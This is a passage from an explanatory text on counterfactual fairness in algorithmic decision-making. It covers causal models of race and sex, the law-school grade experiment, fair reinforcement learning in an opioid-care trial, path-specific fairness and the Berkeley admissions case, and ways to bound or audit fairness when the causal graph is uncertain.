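Ranking by score leaves the protected attribute out of the inputs, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness. It isn't counterfactually fair, because the applicant would have scored 10 points higher if she had belonged to the other group. Ranking by estimated ability is counterfactually fair, but only because it uses her group to remove the effect of coaching.

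An auditor who changed the recorded group but held the score at 70 would reach the opposite verdict on both rules. But someone in group 1 with a score of 70 has an ability of 60, so this auditor is comparing two different people with the same score.

### What a fair predictor can use

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the protected attribute does not affect, either directly or through other variables. Changing the attribute leaves these variables unchanged, so the prediction stays the same. This condition is not necessary, because a predictor can also be counterfactually fair if it uses variables that the attribute affects, provided that the effects cancel, as in $X - 10A$.

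Taken literally, the condition lets a lender use the race of an applicant's mother, because the applicant's race has no effect on her race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the problem would then be the list of protected attributes, which should also include the mother's race.

They describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each with stronger assumptions than the one before:

- **Level 1.** Use only recorded variables that the attribute doesn't affect. The analyst needs to know little more than which variables come causally before which, but there may be few such variables or none.
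- **Level 2.** Assume that an unrecorded variable, such as ability, influences the records with some randomness. Infer its likely values for each person and predict from those.
- **Level 3.** Assume that each record is an exact function of its causes and an error term. Subtract the part that the attribute explains and predict from what is left over. The test-score example is at this level.

Stronger assumptions let the predictor extract more information from the records. The data can contradict some of these assumptions but can never fully confirm them.

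### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues demonstrated the definition by predicting law students' average first-year grades. They used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, which recorded each student's race, sex, law school entrance exam (LSAT) score, grade-point average (GPA) before law school and average first-year grade.

They believed that race and sex affect the LSAT and the GPA, which left nothing to use at level 1. At level 2 they assumed that a hidden variable $K$, which they called knowledge, influences all the grades and is independent of race $R$ and sex $S$. For example,

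$$\text{GPA} = b + w_K K + w_R R + w_S S + \text{noise}.$$

The first-year grade has a similar equation, and the LSAT has a version suited to whole-number scores. They inferred $K$ for each student and predicted the first-year grade from $K$ alone. At level 3 they predicted the GPA and LSAT from race and sex, and used only the errors, meaning how far each student's actual GPA and LSAT were above or below the predictions.

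They fitted each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

| Predictor | Inputs | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, level 3 | Unexplained part of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5% to 6% larger than the full predictor's and 3% to 4% larger than the unaware predictor's. We can't tell from these seemingly small differences how much predictive power the fair predictors kept, because the comparison doesn't include a predictor that gives every student the average grade. Kusner and colleagues think that race and sex bias the first-year grade too. If they are right, some of the lost accuracy was in predicting the effects of that bias, and a fair school might not want to predict those.

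To test whether the full and unaware predictors were fair, they assumed the level 2 model was true and simulated each student's records as if the student were of a different race or sex. The full predictor's results changed with race, and the unaware predictor's changed somewhat less. Neither changed much with sex, because sex had little effect on GPA or LSAT in the fitted model. This test measures how unfair the predictors would be if the model were right, but it doesn't check whether the model is right.

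### When accuracy rewards unfairness

Training for accuracy sometimes produces a fair predictor without any constraint. Suppose the first-year grade in the test-score example equals ability. A system given both the score and the group predicts the grade perfectly with $X - 10A$, which is fair. Kusner and colleagues prove this for linear models with the same causal structure. Their example is an insurer that knows which drivers have red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red and have more accidents, while members of one race prefer red but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that uses both color and race can separate the two reasons for owning a red car, but one that uses only color will overcharge members of that race.

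If the university removes the group from the inputs, its predictions become both less accurate and unfair. If half of the applicants are in each group and ability has a standard deviation of 10, the best linear prediction rises by 0.8 points for each point of score. Our applicant's predicted grade would therefore have been 8 points higher if she had been in group 1.

But suppose coaching continues and adds 5 points to the first-year grades of group 1. The most accurate prediction is now $X - 5A$, which is 70 for our applicant as she is and 75 had she been in group 1. Adding the group back to the inputs no longer makes the predictions fair, because the grades that the system is trained to predict now depend on the group.

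Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, prove that an optimal decision rule can be counterfactually fair if and only if there is no *response incentive* on the protected attribute. There is a response incentive on an attribute when every optimal rule would, in at least some cases, give a different decision if someone changed the attribute.

It's possible to rule out a response incentive by looking at a causal graph, without knowing the equations. The graph allows one only if all of these hold for some input $W$:

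1. The attribute affects $W$, directly or through other variables, or is itself $W$.
2. The decision affects the system's objective, such as its accuracy score.
3. $W$ carries information relevant to the objective that the other inputs and the decision do not already contain.

Carey and colleagues illustrate this with an invented system that predicts car accidents from marital status and home address. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Age affects accidents but not the system's inputs, and marital status affects neither accidents nor addresses.

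| Attribute | Does it affect an input? | Is that input informative? | Can accuracy reward unfairness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No | | No |
| Marital status | Yes, it is an input | No | No |
| Race | Yes, the address | Yes | Yes |

A system could still treat married people differently, for instance because of a chance pattern in its training data, but this would not make it more accurate. In contrast, the most accurate system responds to a person's race even though race is not one of its inputs.

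Even when the graph allows an incentive, the actual equations may remove it. If the university knows both the score and the group and the grade equals ability, all three conditions hold, but the coaching effect cancels exactly, so there is no response incentive. The graph is therefore more useful for ruling out an incentive than for showing that one exists. Developers can apply it before training, which is an advantage over testing each finished model. The theorem covers only single decisions and optimal rules, so an imperfectly trained system may be unfair even when unfairness wouldn't improve its performance.

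### Decisions over time

When a system makes a series of decisions about a person, a protected attribute can affect the person's situation repeatedly, both directly and through earlier decisions. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to this setting. Its motivating example is PowerED, a trial of a 12-week program for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, a reinforcement learning agent gave each patient a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute call with a counselor, based partly on how much pain the patient had reported. Research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report less pain for cultural reasons, so an agent that isn't given patients' ethnicity might still assign Hispanic patients fewer calls with a counselor.

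Let $h_t$ be a patient's history up to week $t$: their attribute, reported states, past treatments and past outcomes. If $D_t$ is the treatment the agent chooses, a fair policy must satisfy

$$P\big(D_t(a') = d \mid h_t\big) = P\big(D_t(a) = d \mid h_t\big)$$

every week, for every treatment $d$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute. The counterfactual changes the attribute from the start but keeps the patient's background factors and all past treatments as they were.

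Keeping past treatments fixed has a similar consequence to using the stepwise default for side effects. Suppose an unfair system gives a patient no live calls for six weeks because of her ethnicity, and a fair system then takes over. In the counterfactual she misses the same calls, so any damage this did appears in both cases, and counterfactual fairness doesn't require the new system to make up for it.

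In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a policy to meet this requirement. They first estimate what each patient's reported states and outcomes would have been under every value of the attribute. They replace the patient's state with the list of estimated states, and the outcome with the average of the estimated outcomes, weighted by group size. Then they train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the altered records. If the estimates are right, the list is the same whichever group the patient belongs to, so every policy based on it is counterfactually fair.

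Estimating the list is the hard part. Wang, Shi and colleagues assumed that background factors simply add to each state and outcome. Zhang and colleagues assume only that each state and outcome depends on a single background factor and always rises with it. Under this assumption, a patient whose reported pain is at the 75th percentile among people in their group with the same past would also have been at the 75th percentile in any other group.

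Suppose first-week pain scores are spread evenly from 0 to 4 in one group and from 2 to 10 in another. A patient in the first group who reports 3 is at the 75th percentile, so she would have reported 8 in the second group. Adding the 4-point difference between the group averages to her score would give 7 instead.

This assumption supplies the same kind of information whose absence made harm impossible to identify from a trial. The data show how pain scores are distributed in each group, but not which score in one group corresponds to which score in the other, so Zhang and colleagues pair them by rank. They point out that this pairing is less plausible when a background factor has opposite effects in different groups, or when several factors matter and no single number can summarize them.

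In simulations where the assumption held but the noise was not additive, their method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random, and it became fairer with more training data. It also produced worse outcomes than policies trained without a fairness requirement. They then applied it to the records of 207 PowerED patients. They measured unfairness as the share of weekly decisions that would have changed if the patient's attribute had been different, averaged over 50 repeats.

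| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Leaves the attribute out | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Additive noise (2025 method) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Matching by rank (2026 method) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Leaving the attribute out removed most of the unfairness. The new method removed some of the rest for every attribute except sex, where it did slightly worse than leaving the attribute out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that so little unfairness remained for sex that estimation errors outweighed the improvement.

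These figures are somewhat biased toward the new method. Nobody knows what a real patient would have reported as a member of another group, so Zhang and colleagues measured unfairness with counterfactuals estimated by their own method. They acknowledge that the figures are only as accurate as those estimates.

The PowerED results show almost no loss from requiring fairness, but also almost no benefit from choosing calls well. All the policies, including one that chose at random, had estimated values between 56.9 and 57.5, and the differences were no larger than the typical variation between repeats. The method also cannot account for a limited supply of counselors, although saving their time was one of the program's purposes.

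### The parallel with harm

Counterfactual harm and counterfactual fairness both compare an actual case with an altered one, and both keep the person's background factors fixed.

| | Counterfactual harm | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| What we change | The action, to the default | The protected attribute |
| What we compare | How well off the person is | The decision about the person |
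| What counts against the decision | Only losses | Any difference |

A decision can satisfy one definition and violate the other because the two compare different things. A hospital that gives treatment 2 to everybody is counterfactually fair, even though it kills some patients who would have lived untreated. A hospital that gives treatment 1 to men and nothing to women harms nobody compared with no treatment, but it is unfair. An analyst measuring harm needs to know what the action does to the person, while one checking fairness needs to know how the attribute shaped the information behind the decision.

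We can combine the two comparisons by writing $Y(a, x)$ for the outcome of a person with attribute $a$ under action $x$. Harm compares outcomes under different actions with the attribute fixed. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, instead compare outcomes under different attributes with the action fixed, and limit how much a person may gain from belonging to their group:

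$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a, x) \mid A = a, L = l] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a', x) \mid A = a, L = l] < \tau,$$

where $L$ is what the decision-maker knows about the person and $\tau$ is the largest gain allowed.

In their example, a city can give one person a subsidy to move to a better-connected neighborhood. Because of discrimination, the move would raise ten-year income by $150,000 for a member of the majority but only $100,000 for a member of the minority. A city that maximizes total income gives the subsidy to the majority member, who would gain $50,000 less if they belonged to the minority. A limit of $40,000 on that difference rules this out, so the subsidy goes to the minority member and total income is $50,000 lower. Like counterfactual harm, this limit applies in only one direction, since it restricts how much people can gain because of their group but not how much they can lose.

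Counterfactual fairness compares a person's actual attribute with every other value it could take, so it doesn't need a default, as counterfactual harm does. But someone still has to decide which of the person's other characteristics would change with the attribute.

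## What does it mean to change a person's race or sex in a causal model?

Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with a version of the same person who belongs to another group. That version might differ only in what the decision-maker sees, or in everything that group membership has shaped since birth, such as schooling, income and ambitions.

Suppose a graduate school has two departments. Mathematics admits anyone who scores at least 60 on an entrance exam. History gets more applications per place, so its cutoff is 75. Ana scores 70 and applies to history, which rejects her. Where she grew up, boys receive extra coaching that adds 8 points to their scores, and teachers steer boys toward mathematics and girls toward history. If Ana had been a boy, she would have applied to mathematics.

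| What we change | Department | Score | Decision | Verdict on the actual rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sex on her form | History | 70 | Reject | Fair |
| Everything her sex influenced | Mathematics | 78 | Admit | Unfair |

The narrow comparison tests whether anyone who handled Ana's application treated her worse because she is a woman, and nobody did. The broad comparison tests whether she would have got in if she had been male all her life, and she would have. Kusner and colleagues' definition uses the broad comparison, because changing the attribute also changes anything it influences. Both comparisons use the same equations, so the equations don't determine which one fairness requires.

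### Permitted and forbidden paths

Ana's sex could affect the decision directly, or indirectly through her exam score or her choice of department. Path-specific fairness lets a designer permit some of these paths and forbid others, much as path-specific harm counts only selected effects of an action.

Write $a$ for Ana's actual sex, $a'$ for the alternative, $E$ for the exam score and $D$ for the department. If only the route through the department is permissible, the decision to compare with is

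$$\hat{Y}\big(a',\ E(a'),\ D(a)\big).$$

This is the decision for an applicant whose form gives the other sex, who has the score Ana would have had as a man, and who applies to the department Ana actually chose. The decision about Ana is fair if, given what we know about her, it has the same distribution as this counterfactual decision. Ana would have scored $E(a') = 78$ as a man, and the department she chose, $D(a)$, is history. The school would have admitted her with that score, so the rejection is unfair. If the route through the exam is also permissible, her score stays at 70 and the rejection is fair.

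Silvia Chiappa's *Path-specific counterfactual fairness* (2018) applies this test to individuals. Her method corrects the variables on forbidden routes and leaves the others unchanged. With this method, the school would add 8 points to women's scores but keep a higher cutoff for history, and Ana would get in.

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), Nabi and Shpitser instead measure the average effect along the forbidden routes across the population. They then look for the model that is closest to the data while keeping this average within a narrow range. The lender who decides by birthday and sex would pass, because the method constrains only the average.

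In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus and colleagues label variables instead of routes. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some route from the attribute to the decision passes through no resolving variable. A proxy is a variable, such as a first name, that the attribute influences and that should not affect the decision.

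These labels have opposite defaults for forgotten variables. If the school forgets to label the exam, the route through it counts as discrimination under a rule that lists department choice as resolving, but is acceptable under a rule that lists first names as a proxy. A designer who isn't sure the list is complete therefore has to decide which mistake would be worse.

### The Berkeley admissions case

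The standard example of a disputed path is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap disappeared, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

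Two imaginary departments are enough to reproduce the overall figures. One admits 50% of its applicants and the other 30%, regardless of sex. If 70% of men but only 25% of women apply to the first, the university admits

$$0.7 \times 50\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 44\% \text{ of men}, \qquad 0.25 \times 50\% + 0.75 \times 30\% = 35\% \text{ of women}.$$

In this example, sex has no direct effect on admission, but it has an effect of 9 percentage points through department choice. Two people who agree about every number and arrow in the causal graph can still disagree about whether all or none of that gap is discriminatory, because one forbids the route through department choice and the other permits it.

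Pearl identifies intentional discrimination with the direct effect. This is reasonable if the question is whether the admissions committees were biased, since they did not choose where people applied. It is less convincing if the question is about the university, which could have moved places from one department to another. It also matters why women chose as they did. In Pearl's more detailed graph of the case, sex influences career objectives, which influence the choice of department. The graph doesn't show whether women formed their objectives freely or because other people had discouraged them.

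The answer also depends on the theory of justice. Tang and colleagues distinguish corrective justice, in which a wrongdoer makes amends to a victim, from distributive justice, which concerns how to share goods such as university places. If fairness is corrective, Berkeley owed women nothing for pressure from their schools and families, but the source of that pressure matters less if fairness is distributive. An analyst who marks department choice as permitted is therefore making a moral judgment about who is responsible for what, which no admissions data could confirm.

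### Is sex separable from its effects?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the problem is in the graph itself, before anyone classifies its paths. A graph with an arrow from sex to department choice assumes modularity, which means that we can change one mechanism without changing the others. They argue that this assumption is false for sex and race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Suppose a causal graph shows Catholicism causing people to attend Sunday Mass. By modularity, we could have all Catholics attend Saturday services at a temple instead, without changing anything else about Catholicism or its effects. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so this change would alter the religion. They call this relation constitutive. A cause comes before its effect, whereas a constitutive feature helps make something what it is at a given moment, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make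 up a water molecule.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think department choice is related to sex in the same way. In our society "math is a male-y thing", as they put it, and this is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. If so, we cannot remove the pattern of department choices and then measure the effect of "sex on its own".

They support this with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The rejections are irrational and unkind, but they are not the special kind of wrong that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social significance. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and faced disadvantages in many parts of life, rejecting them would become discrimination in the full sense. Isolating the direct effect of sex therefore removes the facts that make sex a matter of special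 concern.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) concluded that racial discrimination cannot be defined as the effect of race in a counterfactual model. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) reach a similar position by asking which theory of race the counterfactual needs. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a biological trait, we can imagine changing it, but they consider that theory scientifically outdated. If race is a social category that we retain to fight injustice, they doubt that we can vary it separately from that purpose. They conclude that counterfactual fairness probably depends on the biological theory. They dismiss the social theory too quickly, since detecting unfair decisions is one way to fight injustice.

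The objection is most convincing against questions about whole populations. If men and women had always chosen mathematics equally often, being a woman would mean something different, and we can't assume that admissions officers would react to it as they do now. But changing one applicant's sex doesn't change what sex means, because mathematics is just as male-dominated whether Ana is a woman or a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine individuals who depart from the pattern, such as a Catholic who never attends Mass, but they care about such cases only as evidence about the category in general. These cases are more directly relevant to a rule for individual decisions.

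The objection still raises a difficulty even for one applicant. If being steered toward history is part of being a woman where Ana grew up, then changing only the sex on her form gives us an unusual man. We need a reason to compare her with him rather than with a more typical man.

### Changing perceived race

Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the effects of the race a decision-maker perceives. An experimenter can change perceived race by putting a different name on a résumé, without imagining the applicant with a different childhood. Kusner and colleagues also cite perceived race in defending the treatment of race as a cause.

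But it is hard to change a perception of race and nothing else. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, describes a prosecutor who reads an arrest file under the name DeShawn or Connor. If the file doesn't mention the arrestee's neighborhood or criminal record, the name may also change what the prosecutor assumes about them. Conversely, *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) cites evidence that low-status clothing can lead people to see a light-skinned person as Black. Kasirzadeh and Smart add that we cannot say what someone perceives as race until we have said what race is.

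Perceived race is also of little use for judging many automated decisions. A lending model that never receives an applicant's race has no such input to change, so it would automatically pass a fairness test based on perceived race, even if it used postal codes that closely track race.

### Treating the attribute as a bundle

Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of many features that researchers can study one at a time. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a reply to the modularity objection.

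Their illustration is a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its exact shade too, so color and shade are not separate causes. We can still say that redness causes the pecking if we use one model with exact shades, such as crimson and scarlet, another with only broad colors, and a rule that assigns each shade to a color. The broad model is accurate if every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird, a condition called causal consistency.

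Race would be like the broad color, and features such as ancestry, appearance, name and education like the shades. Changing someone's race then means changing enough of these features that the rule assigns the person to another race. Modularity has to hold within each model but not between models, so race can consist partly of social facts and still be a cause.

This answers the claim that such a model is impossible, but it leaves the choice of features open. Changing the name on a résumé from Greg to Jamal may affect employers differently from changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. If the effects differ a lot, "the effect of race" has no single value. Mossé and colleagues regard causal consistency as largely an empirical question, but think choosing which changes matter for discrimination requires moral judgment.

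They illustrate the choice with *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case. An employer had fired a gay man because of his sexual orientation, and the Court had to decide whether this was sex discrimination.

| What stays fixed when we change his sex | Counterfactual employee | Fired? | Sex discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction to men (the majority) | A woman attracted to men | No | Yes |
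| Attraction to the same sex (the dissent) | A woman attracted to women | Yes | No |

The judges could agree on everything the employer did and would have done, and still disagree about which woman to compare the man with.

### Comparing typical members of each group

Leavitt rejects the assumption, shared by many critics and defenders of these models, that an effect of race must be defined with everything else held equal. He considers one decision-maker facing two different people, so he never has to change anyone's race. The researcher chooses how much the two people's other features may differ.

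Let $y(z, v)$ be the probability that a prosecutor brings charges when the file gives race $z$ (1 for Black and 0 for White) and other features $v$. In the all-else-equal effect, both groups have the same mix of features $\rho$:

$$\sum_v \big[y(1, v) - y(0, v)\big]\, \rho(v).$$

In the within-race effect, each group has its own mix, $q_1$ or $q_0$:

$$\sum_v y(1, v)\, q_1(v) \; - \; \sum_v y(0, v)\, q_0(v).$$

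Suppose the prosecutor charges 60% of people arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and 30% of those arrested on Manhattan's wealthy and largely White Upper East Side, regardless of their race. If 80% of Black arrestees and 20% of White arrestees were arrested in Brownsville, and the rest on the Upper East Side, the all-else-equal effect is zero. The within-race effect is $54\% - 36\%$, or 18 percentage points.

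Leavitt shows with real data that the choice matters. He reanalyzed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning in which Hispanic voters evaluated candidates. The within-race effect showed a preference for Hispanic candidates, while the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero.

A mixed effect holds some features equal and lets others vary. In a study of police force, for example, the researcher might hold fixed whether a civilian openly carries a weapon but let dress and neighborhood vary as they do across groups. Choosing which features to hold equal resembles choosing which causal paths to permit, and Leavitt likewise thinks legal or moral standards may guide the choice.

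For a single algorithm, the two extremes are close to rules that don't need a causal model. If the algorithm doesn't use race, as fairness through unawareness requires, and $v$ contains all its inputs, the all-else-equal effect is zero. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the actual mixes of applicants, the within-race effect is the difference between the groups' approval rates, which demographic parity requires to be zero. Leavitt's framework therefore avoids imagining someone with a different race, but we can't use it to determine what would have happened to a particular applicant.

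### Using the model as a stated convention

A more modest reply is that the designer can state which features will change with the attribute and defend that choice, without claiming that the model describes what race or sex really is. Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions that designers should answer when they do this: what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what makes a counterfactual person similar enough to the real one, what they lose by turning race into a variable, and whether their definition could hinder efforts against racial injustice.

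A stated convention would at least make the dispute about Ana easier to understand. The school would have to say that it treats coaching and department choice as acceptable influences, and applicants could object. But applicants have reason to accept a convention only if the school can justify it, and the school has an incentive to choose one that makes its decisions look fair.

### Keeping race and sex fixed

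*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) proposes a test that keeps a person's protected attribute, such as race or sex, at its actual value. The test identifies what else would have had to be different for that person to receive a given decision.

It uses backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation in the model and change the background factors until the model produces the outcome in question. In the simplest version, we proceed as follows:

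1. Divide the background factors into those the person could change and those they could not.
2. Keep the unchangeable factors fixed and draw new values for the others from the general population.
3. Run the equations and keep only the cases with the decision we are asking about.
4. See what the person's opportunities look like in those cases.

"Opportunities" here means a set of features $S$ that the analyst selects, such as qualifications. With an asterisk for values in the imagined cases, the decision rule gives an individual equal opportunity if, for every decision $y^*$,

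$$P\big(S^* \mid \hat{Y}^* = y^*, \hat{Y} = y, X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(S^* \mid \hat{Y}^* = y^*\big).$$

The left side describes this person's ways of receiving decision $y^*$, and the right side describes the whole population's.

In one of Bynum and colleagues' examples, an employer hires every majority applicant but hires minority applicants only if their qualifications are above average. Suppose qualifications have a standard normal distribution in both groups. In the imagined cases where an applicant gets the job, the average qualification is 0 for majority applicants and about 0.8 for minority applicants. The employer therefore fails the test, which doesn't require imagining a minority applicant as a member of the majority.

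We can apply the same idea to Ana. A woman needs to reach 75 points through her own preparation to enter the history department, while a man needs only 67 because coaching gives him the other 8. If preparation counts as opportunity, men and women have unequal opportunities. This agrees with the broad comparison, even though we never change Ana's sex.

In other cases the new test gives a different result. Random decisions are counterfactually fair, but they can fail the new test. Bynum and colleagues simulated job applicants from two age groups. When both groups had similar qualifications, a model passed if it used only factors unrelated to age. When one qualification differed between the groups because of unequal access to training, no model passed. A random rule would fail too, because people hired at random from each group would still differ in that qualification.

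Bynum and colleagues got the same result when they tested four predictors, including a counterfactually fair one and a random one, on 5,000 students from the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. All four predictors failed when opportunity included a student's LSAT score.

Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness in such cases requires changing the process that produced the unequal scores. They may be right about society, but a test that even random choice fails does little to help a developer choose between predictors. The developer can make the test possible to pass by deciding that the difference in LSAT scores is acceptable and removing the score from the set of opportunities. If the set contains only the parts of LSAT scores and grades that race and sex don't explain, the counterfactually fair predictor always passes because it uses nothing else.

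## Can counterfactual fairness be checked?

Even people who agree on what should change with a protected attribute may be unable to tell whether a decision rule is fair. Suppose a university tests applicants from two groups. In group 0, half score 60 and half score 70. In group 1, where everyone gets coaching, half score 70 and half score 80. The university subtracts 10 points from every score in group 1 and ranks applicants by the result.

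Coaching might add 10 points to everybody's score, or it might add 20 points for people who would otherwise score 60 and nothing for people who would otherwise score 70. Either way, half of group 1 scores 70 and half scores 80.

| Applicant in group 0 | Actual rating | Rating in group 1 if coaching helps everyone equally | Rating in group 1 if coaching helps only weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
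| Scores 60 | 60 | 70 − 10 = 60 | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Scores 70 | 70 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 70 − 10 = 60 |

The rule is counterfactually fair if coaching helps everyone equally, but if coaching helps only weaker applicants, every applicant would have had a different rating in the other group. More test scores would not show which is true. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) remark in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

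In this example the analyst knows the causal graph but not the equations. Often the graph is uncertain too. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) imagine a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, and a job leaves less time for study. Experts could disagree about whether race also affects study time, or a job affects graduation, in other ways, and each answer implies a different counterfactual version of the same student.

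The data may also omit a common cause of two variables. If motivation raises both college grades and test scores but nobody recorded it, an analyst may mistake its influence for an effect of grades on scores.

### Bounds when the equations are unknown

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, assume that the causal graph is known and that there are no unmeasured common causes. They prove that the data leave a counterfactual decision rate undetermined exactly when the rate is for people with a particular value of some variable that the attribute affects and that influences the decision. The test score is such a variable, so we can work out how group 0 as a whole would have fared in group 1, but not how its members who scored 70 would have.

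As with harm, the data still give bounds. When the score $X$ is the only such variable, the chance of admission for someone in group $a$ with score $x$, had they been in group $a'$, satisfies

$$\min_{x'} P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid a', x') \;\le\; P\big(\hat{Y}(a') = 1 \mid a, x\big) \;\le\; \max_{x'} P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid a', x').$$

Suppose the university now uses a lottery that favors higher scores. In group 1 it admits 50% of applicants who score 70 and 60% of those who score 80. An applicant in group 0 who scored 70 would therefore have had a chance of admission between 50% and 60% in group 1. If the auditor tolerates a difference of 5 percentage points, they can reach one of three verdicts.

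| Her actual chance | Change if she had been in group 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | −5 to +5 points | Fair |
| 52% | −2 to +8 points | Undetermined |
| 40% | +10 to +20 points | Unfair |

These bounds do not account for how common each score is. If three quarters of group 1 scored 80, at least half of the group 0 members who scored 70 would have scored 80 had they been in group 1, and the lower bound would rise from 50% to 55%. *PC-Fairness* (2019) reports tighter bounds than earlier methods and extends them to path-specific fairness.

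Wu and colleagues also use their bounds to repair an existing classifier. They change its decisions with probabilities chosen to keep the bounds within the tolerance while making as few errors as possible. The repaired classifier is fair whatever the equations are, as long as the graph is right. But the method may give up accuracy to prevent unfairness that would arise only under false equations.

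### Fairness under several models at once

A university that cannot choose between the two accounts of coaching can be fair under both only by giving every applicant the same rating. If coaching helps everyone equally, an applicant with a 60 in group 0 must get the same rating as one with a 70 in group 1, and a 70 in group 0 the same rating as an 80 in group 1. If coaching helps only weaker applicants, a 60 in group 0 must get the same rating as an 80 in group 1, and a 70 in group 0 the same rating as a 70 in group 1. Together, these conditions make all four ratings equal.

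Russell and colleagues make this argument in general: as the number of candidate models grows, the only predictors that are exactly fair in all of them are constant. They therefore allow a prediction to change by up to $\varepsilon$ when the attribute changes. Let $f_i$ be the prediction for person $i$, and let $f_{ij}$ be the prediction for the same person with a different attribute according to model $j$. For an attribute with two values, they choose the predictor that minimizes

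$$\text{average prediction error} \; + \; \lambda \sum_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{0,\ |f_i - f_{ij}| - \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on unfairness, and $n$ is the number of people. The designer trains a predictor for each of several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the predictor with the smallest $\lambda$ among those that meet the tolerance.

With $\varepsilon = 5$, our university could halve the differences between its corrected ratings, giving 62.5 instead of 60 and 67.5 instead of 70. If coaching helps everyone equally, changing an applicant's group would not change their rating. If coaching helps only weaker applicants, it would change every applicant's rating by exactly 5. The university would have less information about who is able, and no protection if a third account of coaching, which nobody had proposed, turned out to be true.

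Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, combine the experts' graphs instead of training one predictor to satisfy them all. The more cautious of their two methods excludes a variable if even one expert thinks the attribute affects it. Zennaro and Ivanovska warn that the combined graph may well have no arrows.

### Learning the graph from data

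Causal discovery algorithms search for graphs that match the statistical patterns in a data set, but many graphs can match the same patterns. Suppose the attribute $A$ is correlated with $C$, but the correlation disappears among people with the same value of $B$. This pattern fits $A \to B \to C$, $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and $A \leftarrow B \to C$. $A$ affects $B$ only in the first of these graphs.

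Zuo and colleagues sort variables by whether the attribute affects them in all of the matching graphs, in some or in none. A predictor that uses only variables the attribute affects in none of the graphs is certain to be fair if the true graph is among the matches. They tested this on 100 random graphs, each with 10 variables and linear equations.

| Variables used | Average unfairness | Prediction error |
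|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except the attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Those the attribute does not affect in at least one matching graph | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Those the attribute does not affect in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |
| Those the attribute does not affect in any matching graph | 0 | 1.137 |

Most of the loss of accuracy comes from requiring the predictor to be fair. A fair predictor built with the true graph has an error of 1.065, and not knowing the graph raises this only to 1.137.

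Zuo and colleagues prove that if no recorded variable affects the attribute, then the attribute affects each other variable either in all of the matching graphs or in none, which removes the uncertainty about which variables to use. The assumption is natural for sex, which study habits cannot cause. They applied this result to the mathematics grades of 395 students, and their algorithm classed weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out, and study time as affected by sex. Leaving out these four variables along with sex raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51 and reduced the measured unfairness from 0.761 to zero. But the zero was guaranteed, because the counterfactuals came from the same learned graph that determined which variables to leave out.

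Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, ask how much an auditor's verdict depends on the graph. They resample the data many times, learn a set of graphs from each sample, and fit linear equations to every graph. Each fitted model gives a counterfactual version of every person, which they feed to the classifier. They then count two kinds of change:

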